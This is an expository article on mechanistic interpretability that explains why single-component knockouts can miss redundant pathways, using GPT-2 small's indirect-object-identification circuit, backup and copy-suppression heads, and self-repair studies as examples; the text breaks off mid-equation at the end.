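# Redundant pathways in neural network circuits and the subset-knockout test of completeness

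## Circuits, knockouts and the name-completion task in GPT-2 small

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. One of the field's main products is the circuit, a small set of the network's components that researchers propose as the source of a particular behaviour. To check a circuit, they switch off everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. An incomplete circuit may still pass this check, because a network can contain several pathways that each produce the same behaviour, and the circuit may include only some of them.

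Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran into this problem in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They proposed a stricter test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and compares what is left of the behaviour in each. Interpretability has moved on since, and GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models when they wrote. But researchers still use the name-completion task they studied as a test bed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, use it on GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture, alongside audits of circuit claims in models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the task to Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

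### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Twelve layers then process these vectors. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

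*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every head and every MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which every later component takes its input. Each layer therefore adds to the work of earlier layers rather than replacing it. Heads in the same layer operate in parallel, and their outputs add up. A component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 9, or the final logits, without its output passing through any component in between. This design makes redundancy easy, because three heads in different places can all add the same name to the sum.

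At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key for that token and for every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's token. The head then copies some of the attended token's content, called the value, to the current position. Another component can therefore alter the head's query, and so change which tokens it attends to, without changing the tokens' values.

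Researchers can represent the model as a graph M, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit C is a subset of that graph. Wang and colleagues use attention heads as components and specify the token position at which each head matters, so a head can belong to the circuit at one word but not at another. The usual notation is layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

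### Knockouts

Because a circuit cannot be run separately from its transformer, researchers run the whole model and knock out every component outside the circuit. Knocking out a component, also called ablation, means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. Researchers then treat the model's output as the circuit's output.

The replacement value used in a knockout matters more than one might expect. A head's output on a prompt x is μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a set of reference prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x.

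- Zero ablation puts in 0. Both parts go.
- Mean ablation puts in μ, so only the part that varies from prompt to prompt goes.
- Resample ablation puts in μ + δ(x′), the head's output on some other prompt x′. The head still delivers a realistic signal, but about the wrong sentence.

Zero is the crudest choice because later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and deleting that offset can do damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used the mean instead. Zero ablation is still in use, however. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value but uses it for the main experiments and repeats them with the mean as a check. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero because its mean ablations often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal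 ablation for interpretability*, add another option, a constant fitted so that the knockout does as little harm as possible.

The choice of ablation method also changes what a circuit must include. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with the name-completion task. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Under mean ablation, the mean activations already provide that, so the circuit only has to include what selects the right name.

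### The task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence with the name of its indirect object. For example, the next word after "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a ring to" should be "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 words, varying which name comes first. They call the resulting distribution p_IOI.

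The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, and it gives the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). The probability of the correct name averages only 49%, because many other words could follow "to", but the logit difference compares only the two names.

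F(M) is the full model's average logit difference over p_IOI, and F(C) is the same average after knocking out everything outside C.

Mean ablation needs reference prompts to average over. The IOI prompts are unsuitable because every prompt in p_IOI has a repeated name. If a head detects repeated names, its average over p_IOI would still encode the repetition, and a knockout would leave part of the head's contribution in place. Wang and colleagues therefore average over a second distribution, p_ABC, which uses the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "While Gary and Nora were working at the office, Naomi gave a ring to". No name repeats in these prompts, and none is the right answer. The average keeps what the two distributions share, such as the sentence structure and the fact that a given position holds a name, and removes the rest.

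They also take a separate average for each template. The third token is a name in a prompt that begins "Then, Mary and John", but it is the word "and" in one that begins "While Mary and John". Averaging across both would blur the grammar as well as the names, so the knockout would disturb more than the task.

### The 26 heads

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names so far, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. To locate the heads that implement this algorithm, they worked backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt but replaced the signal that one head sends to one chosen destination with the signal from a matching ABC prompt. If this changed the logit difference a lot, they treated the head as important and then looked for the heads that feed into it.

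The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. It includes 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. The table follows the listing in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which retested the circuit.

| Class | Heads | Where they act in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "were", just after the first "John" |
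| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" |

Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first and record the first one's position. Previous token heads and induction heads produce the same result in two steps. A previous token head copies information about the first "John" onto the next word, "were". An induction head then uses that copy to attend from the second "John" to "were", and its output also indicates the position of the first "John".

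S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The evidence for this step is good. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts in which the two names were swapped, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning that the name movers now copied the wrong name by almost as large a margin as they had copied the right one.

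Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Their copying is quite general. When fed a name directly, each of the three heads puts that name among its top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the attended name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the penalty when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later described head 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses that term.

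Backup name mover heads, the largest class of heads in the circuit, contribute little while the model is intact but take over much of the copying when the name movers are knocked out. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out all three name movers at once.

The list leaves out the MLPs, but Wang and colleagues never knock them out when testing the circuit, so in practice the circuit is 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Removing every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The number of heads also depends on how the circuit is defined. He and colleagues look for the smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from one prompt to another, carry over the first prompt's answer. By that definition, the set for GPT-2 small has three heads.

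### Faithfulness

The gap |F(M) − F(C)|, with the whole circuit intact, measures faithfulness. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore keeps 87% of that difference, with F(C) at about 3.10.

The 87% figure is somewhat doubtful. A table in the paper's appendix lists the effect of removing head 9.9 alone from the circuit, and the starting value there, which should be F(C), is 2.62. That would make the figure 74%, and the paper does not reconcile the two numbers. The reference prompts may explain part of the difference, since Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's measured faithfulness rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the averages. They also found that resample ablation lowers the score. Knocking out individual connections between components,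 rather than whole heads as Wang and colleagues did, raises it, in one version to a median well above 100%. The score also varies a great deal between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Zhang and colleagues examined the prompts where GPT-2 small picked the wrong name, which were 884 of the 100,000 they tested. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit chose the correct name. This disagreement barely affects the average logit difference because the errors are so rare. But an account of how the model chooses a name should presumably cover its wrong choices too, and the circuit is missing something that produces them.

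The original paper also describes a smaller circuit that shows the problem with faithfulness more clearly. Wang and colleagues built a naive version with 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no backup or negative name movers, yet its gap to the full model is 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Part of the reason may be that omissions can cancel. The negative name movers reduce the logit difference, and knocking out those two heads raises the larger circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's. A circuit without them can therefore also lack some helpful heads and still match the model. Judged by faithfulness alone, the 13-head circuit would be the better explanation, even though it leaves out heads that copy the correct name when the name movers fail. F(C) measures whether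 a circuit can produce the behaviour, which a circuit can do without containing everything the model uses to produce it.

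## Why removing one part at a time misses OR gates

An example with two made-up components shows how a circuit can lose a working part of the mechanism without losing any faithfulness.

Call the components a and b. Let a = 1 when component a is present and a = 0 after a knockout, and likewise for b. F is the strength of the behaviour, for instance a logit difference. The two components can combine in three basic ways:

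- In an OR gate, either component is enough for the full effect: F = 4·max(a, b).
- In an AND gate, the effect requires both: F = 4ab.
- In an adder gate, each component contributes its own share: F = 2a + 2b.

F is 4 in all three cases when both components are present, so we can't tell from the intact model's F which gate it contains. The table shows the damage (the fall in F) from removing a, b or both. The last column gives F(C) for a circuit C that contains a but not b.

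| Gate | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Joint damage minus sum of single damages | F(C) with only a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up the damage from removing each component alone gives the right total only for the adder gate. For the AND gate the sum is 8, because the whole effect is counted once for each component. For the OR gate the sum is 0, as if nothing in the model produced the behaviour.

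The full model has F(M) = 4, so the one-branch circuit has a faithfulness gap of 4 for the AND gate and 2 for the adder. In those cases, a faithfulness check would show that something was missing. For the OR gate, the gap is 0. A circuit containing only b would also have a gap of 0, so two research groups could propose circuits that share no components, and both would look perfectly faithful. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) notes that automated methods for finding circuits can also drop a branch.

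### From "no effect" to "not involved"

It is natural to leave a component out of a circuit because removing it changed nothing. Written out in full, the argument for doing so is:

1. Knocking out a leaves F unchanged.
2. The knockout removed all the task information that a passes to later components.
3. If a helps to produce the behaviour, then knocking out a alone changes F.
4. Therefore, a does not help to produce the behaviour.

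The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 3 is false. It assumes that removing any one contributor changes the result. In the OR gate, component a can supply the whole effect, yet removing it changes nothing because b supplies the effect too. The measurement is correct, since F does stay at 4 when a is removed. The knockout is also complete by definition in this example, though in a real model that depends on the replacement value.

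The same argument applied to b would imply that neither component helps to produce the behaviour. This is false, because removing both takes F from 4 to 0. The experiment supports only the much weaker claim that a makes no difference while b is present, and that does not justify leaving a out of an account of how the model works.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone ran knockouts on neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the reasoning behind these experiments to David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory of causation. On this theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E happens when C happens and would not have happened without C. A knockout tests for this dependence. Premise 3 treats such dependence as necessary for causation, but Lewis noted in 1986 that it is sufficient and not necessary.

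Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so its breaking depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither throw caused it. This is overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes act at once.

In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a second cause would have produced if the first had not. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Mueller classifies the backup heads of GPT-2 small as a case of preemption.

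Mueller points out that a saturating unit can make a network behave like an OR gate, even without a literal max function. Suppose a unit applies the logistic function to its input, which starts at −4, and each of two neurons adds 8 when active. The unit's output is 0.02 with neither neuron active, 0.98 with one and almost exactly 1 with both. Removing both neurons therefore lowers the output by about 0.98, but removing either one alone lowers it by only about 0.02, so testing them one at a time would make both effects look negligible.

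According to Mueller, ordinary ablation finds the acting cause in a case of preemption and misses only the standby. That is true only if the standby replaces less than the whole effect. If it replaces all of it, removing the acting cause changes nothing. Suppose instead that the standby b can supply 70% of what the acting cause a supplies, so that F = 4·max(a, 0.7b). Removing a lowers F by 1.2, removing b leaves F unchanged, and removing both lowers F by 4. Removing one component at a time therefore detects a, but with less than a third of its real importance, and misses b.

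With partial preemption, researchers can search for missing components by knocking out the one they have found and checking which others then start to matter. With overdetermination, they may have no first component to start from and would have to try combinations instead. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

It is less clear how often real networks contain overdetermination. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up. Such adder gates are much less of a problem, because removing any one component measurably changes the output. But engineers can prune or distil many networks without much loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy of some kind is common.

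Single knockouts can miss partly redundant components even when removing one has a small effect. Effects in neural networks are matters of degree, but Mueller argues that researchers usually choose a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it. Missing a few components to keep the search tractable would be reasonable if the omissions were random. But networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case single knockouts would keep missing the same kinds. I find this argument stronger than the one about thresholds, though it rests on a possibility rather than a measurement.

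### Noising and denoising

A knockout removes a component's output from a normal run of the model. Researchers can also start with a run in which the behaviour is absent and restore outputs from a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain when to use each approach in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Activation patching copies a component's output, or activation, from one run of the model into another. It usually involves a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, on which it does not. For the IOI task, the corrupted prompt can be an ABC prompt.

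- Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary to maintain it.
- Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to restore it.

Resample ablation is a form of noising. Zero and mean ablation work in the same direction but use a constant instead of the corrupted activation, so they share its weaknesses.

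In the two-component example, both a and b are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching a alone gives these results, and patching b alone gives the same ones:

| Gate | Fall in F from noising a | Rise in F from denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 0 |
| Adder | 2 | 2 |

Denoising one component at a time finds both inputs to the OR gate but neither input to the AND gate, and noising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric, and that a component can pass one test and fail the other.

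The denoising effect minus the noising effect is +4 for OR, −4 for AND and 0 for the adder. The joint damage minus the sum of the single damages gives the same numbers, because both quantities equal F(1, 0) + F(0, 1) − F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), where F(a, b) is the value of F in state (a, b). With only two components, comparing noising with denoising therefore reveals an OR gate without removing both branches together.

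Denoising should not simply replace knockouts, because it can restore the behaviour from one slice of the circuit and leave the rest unidentified. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words, but denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output does not restore the behaviour while "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron's clean activation does, because that activation already contains the result of every earlier step.

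Denoising can also miss preemption. If component a suppresses b's output whenever a is working, b's activation in the clean run contains almost nothing, so copying it into the corrupted run restores almost nothing. Mueller recommends a broader test that ablates active components and also injects high activations into inactive ones. This could reveal an inactive backup, but the results are harder to interpret, because a component that can produce the behaviour when forced on may play no part in producing it normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a few directions within an activation can change a model's behaviour by switching on a normally dormant pathway. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a similar warning about interventions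 that recruit hidden circuits.

### Interactions between knockouts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a preprint from June with Mueller among its authors, extend this arithmetic to any number of components. Let Y(S) be the model's output after noising every component in the set S, so that Y(∅) is the output of the intact model. For two components A and B, their theorem says:

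Y(∅) − Y({A, B}) = [Y(∅) − Y({A})] + [Y(∅) − Y({B})] + xINT(A, B)

The damage from removing A and B together is the sum of the damage from removing each alone, plus a cross-interaction, xINT. This term is also the amount by which the effect of removing B changes once A is gone. In the example, xINT is +4 for the OR gate, −4 for the AND gate and 0 for the adder. Removing b from the OR gate causes 0 damage while a is present and 4 once a is gone.

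For larger sets, the theorem adds one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. Checking pairs is not always enough. In an OR gate with three branches, F = 4·max(a, b, c), the damage is 0 after removing any one or two components and 4 after removing all three. The pairwise interactions are all zero and the three-way interaction is +4. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million interaction terms, so single-head scores cannot determine the effect of a group knockout.

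A second quantity, INT, measures how a single component interacts with the rest of the model. It is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, so its sign is the opposite of xINT's. INT is −4 for a component of the OR gate and +4 for a component of the AND gate.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the size of INT cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how much the patch changes the component's activation, how much the change of prompt alters the signals that bypass the component, and the curvature of the function from that point to the output. An adder has no curvature, so it has no interaction. Interactions are also small when the two prompts are similar. On the IOI task, the rankings of heads by noising and by denoising correlate at 0.92 when the corrupted prompt merely swaps the names, but at only 0.51 when it is an ABC prompt. Close agreement between the two rankings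 may therefore reflect the choice of prompts, so it is weak evidence that a model contains no redundancy.

Some benchmarks for circuit-finding methods use Tracr, a tool that compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very small interactions in such models and attribute this to the models being piecewise linear. That cannot be the whole explanation, because max(a, b) is piecewise linear too. But if the measurements are representative, a method could do well on these benchmarks without being tested on a serious OR gate.

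Each head in GPT-2 small was patched on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. A positive effect in the table means that the head's clean activation raises the logit difference.

| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
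| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by denoising, but noising it alone raises the logit difference by 0.473, so someone who only knocked out heads one at a time would classify this head, one of the circuit's three name movers, as harmful.

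The heads that track the repeated name show the reverse pattern, because their information is useful only if later heads act on it. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does under denoising. Neither ranking recovers the circuit, and each misses roughly the heads we would expect it to miss from the simple gates.

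However, a positive cross-interaction (xINT) suggests redundancy only between components that help with the task. Noising the negative name mover 10.7 alone raises the logit difference by 1.25. After S-inhibition head 8.6 is removed, noising 10.7 raises it by only 0.62. The cross-interaction is therefore +0.63, the same sign as for an OR gate, but the heads are not redundant. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference less when head 8.6 is not steering its attention.

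INT does not identify which components can replace each other. Backup head 10.10's effect hardly changes when the three name movers are removed, even though its INT of −0.37 suggests redundancy. Backup head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when they are removed.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also knocked out whole groups of heads. Removing the 26-head circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. If the two groups were branches of an OR gate, removing both would lower it by more than the sum of these, 6.19. Removing both lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the circuit alone, which gives a cross-interaction of −2.52. The heads outside the circuit push the model towards the correct name while the circuit is intact, but towards the wrong one once it is removed. Particular heads inside and outside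 the circuit could still be redundant with each other, because the figure for a whole group can combine many positive and negative interactions.

A milder form of redundancy appears in another task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small favours endings greater than 32. Knocking out the MLP in layer 1 lowers the relevant logit difference by 0.374, and knocking out the MLP in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Knocking out both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, but knocking out either one still has a clear effect, so this redundancy is weaker than the overdetermination Mueller was looking for.

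### Patches that flip an output when ablations do not

Patching and ablation can disagree even in a model without interactions. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a July preprint, for an idealised network that makes a yes-or-no decision. The network adds a constant to the contributions from several components, and the sign of the total decides the output. Khemais compares two inputs, a donor with a positive total and a receiver with a negative one.

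Patching a component replaces its contribution on the receiver with its contribution on the donor, so the total changes by the difference. Ablating the component deletes its contribution on the receiver, so the total changes by the size of that contribution. Either change can be large while the other is small. Khemais uses this to construct cases in which patching any one component flips the receiver's output, but no single ablation does.

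For example, suppose three components each contribute +1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and the constant is +0.5. The donor's total is then 3.5 and the receiver's is −1. Patching any one component adds 1.5 to the receiver's total, which becomes +0.5, so the output flips. Ablating any one adds only 0.5, so the total becomes −0.5 and the output stays the same. Ablating all three brings the total to +0.5 and flips the output.

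Khemais attributes the result to redundancy, which fairly describes the decision, which survives the loss of any one component. But the underlying total is an adder gate, and each ablation halves the receiver's margin from 1 to 0.5. Recording only the final decision hides this drop and makes the components seem not to matter. Accuracy can make an ordinary adder look like an OR gate, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference for exploratory work. The replacement value also contributes to the disagreement between patching and ablation, since the patch puts in +1 and the ablation puts in 0.

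Khemais's ablations edit the network's weights, while most knockouts in circuit research replace activations during a run. He tested the theory on small trained transformers that look up a value from a list of keys, with a marker indicating whether the key is disguised. In one of them, patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the answer 85% of the time, but the network still answered 57% correctly after he removed the relevant directions from that MLP's weights. This example shows patching and ablation disagreeing at only one site, whereas the theorem concerns several components that can each flip the output. Across 39 combinations of ablated components in five such networks, the additive theory predicted the edited network's answers less well where interactions were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

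## Backup heads that take over after a knockout

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed anything. Each class of head they had identified contained several heads doing much the same job, so they suspected that the model had more copies. To test this, they knocked out all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than one would expect from removing the heads that copy the answer to the output.

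### Path patching before and after the knockout

To see which heads were now producing the answer, Wang and colleagues returned to path patching. The full procedure, which isolates what a head sends directly to a chosen destination, has four steps:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and store every head's output.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with one head set to its ABC output and every other head frozen at its IOI output. The MLPs and normalisation steps run as usual.
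3. Record what now reaches the destination, for instance the final vector from which the model computes its logits.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more with the recorded value at the destination, and measure the logit difference.

Path patching freezes the other heads, so their outputs cannot change in response to the patch. This is why it shows large effects for the name movers even though knocking them out reduces performance so little.

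In the intact model, patching the three name movers lowered the logit difference most, and patching the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 raised it most. Wang and colleagues then repeated the measurement with the name movers knocked out. Heads that had helped only slightly became the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads. From the rest, the researchers kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. They add that the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

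The eight heads are a mixed group. In the intact model they behave in four different ways:

| Heads | Behaviour in "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Similar to the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" (the main text describes it as copying this name, the appendix as writing negatively) |

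Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have taken over from the name movers. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so knocking those out cannot change their output. Either they already had their measured effect in the intact model, or the effect grew because the later MLPs or the final normalisation treated the same output differently. The same is true of the S-inhibition heads, which are in layers 7 and 8.

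Knocking out the name mover heads makes the backup heads more important as a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranks GPT-2 small's heads by how much their removal matters. The chance that a backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head rises from 60% to 94% after the knockout.

### Three reasons why a knockout may do little damage

When knocking out a component does little damage, at least three arrangements could be responsible:

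- A parallel branch was already carrying the same information and continues to do so.
- A dormant backup contributed little before and now supplies what is missing, as in preemption.
- A later component was working against the answer and now does so less, because it was responding to the signal that the knockout removed.

A single ablation measures only the final loss, which isn't enough to distinguish these. Researchers can distinguish them by measuring how much each remaining component adds to the logit difference before and after the knockout. This works because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, so researchers can calculate how much each output raises or lowers the two names' logits.

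| Arrangement | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after the knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel branch | Positive | Unchanged |
| Dormant backup | Close to zero | Positive |
| Suppressing component | Negative | Less negative |

A parallel branch hides the knockout of another branch only if both feed a later component that saturates, because direct contributions to the logits add up. In that case, researchers have to compare activations before and after the knockout at that component's input.

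*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) compared the heads that come after the name movers in GPT-2 small before and after the knockout. Some heads' contributions to the answer went from near zero to positive, as a dormant backup's would. The two negative name movers became less negative, and they accounted for 39% of the total compensation. A good part of the apparent takeover therefore came from heads that were already active and opposing the answer.

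### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues explain the negative heads by a mechanism they call copy suppression. In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head does this on ordinary text, not just on the IOI task. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything in the head except this mechanism, they kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

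In the IOI task, the name movers strengthen the prediction of "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and suppressing it. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less to suppress. This explains why Wang and colleagues saw the negative heads weaken, but not why head 10.7 ended up favoring the correct name, since weaker suppression can only bring its contribution up to zero. The head may now suppress "John" more than "Mary" because there is no strong prediction of "Mary" to draw its attention.

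When the name movers are knocked out, backup heads attend more to the name that the name movers had been copying, and they copy it instead. Negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less.

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. McDougall and colleagues took the change in the name movers' output, removed the part that directly raises the correct name's logit, and fed the rest into the queries of later heads. Removing that part made little difference to most backup heads, so something else in the name movers' output, which they did not identify, must suppress the backups.

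### The Hydra effect in a larger model

GPT-2 small might have been an odd case, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that test recall of a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they resample-ablated a whole layer and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

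The study compared each layer's direct and total effects on the logit. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is knocked out and the rest of the model can respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because losing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

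When McGrath and colleagues knocked out one attention layer in Chinchilla, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and after the knockout they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in later layers' changes, but nearly all of the response there came from MLPs lowering the logit less rather than from another attention layer taking over.

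### How complete is the repair?

Removing whole layers is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead removed single heads while models read ordinary text. For their main measurements they used a million tokens from The Pile, the training data of a family of models called Pythia. They used resample ablation and defined self-repair as

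self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Because most heads matter on few tokens, Rushing and Nanda also measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes, but the repair was usually partial. It varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to more than the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, that effect barely predicted how much the output would change after the head was knocked out.

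Some of the repair does not involve any component changing its output. Before computing logits, the model divides its final vector by a scaling factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified. If no other component responds, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

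Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the head's contribution.

For one head in a small Pythia model, this ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda put the overall contribution of normalisation at around 30%. They measured this as a fraction of the head's direct effect, but they describe it in their summary as a fraction of the self-repair. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and they advise readers to treat the average as a rough indication.

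The MLPs contribute through individual neurons that partly cancel a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the repairing neurons differ between prompts. For a head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

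Rushing and Nanda are somewhat reassured that the repair is partial. Researchers looking for a circuit only need to know whether a component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a weakened effect should be noticeable. This is reasonable for ordinary text. It helps less on a narrow task such as IOI, where knocking out the three most important heads reduced performance by only 5%. Rushing and Nanda warn that repair may be complete in such settings.

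### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the IOI task with larger models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and six Pythia models. They removed the heads that contribute most to the correct name, which play the part of name movers, and divided the result into separate terms:

H = D − R − B − N

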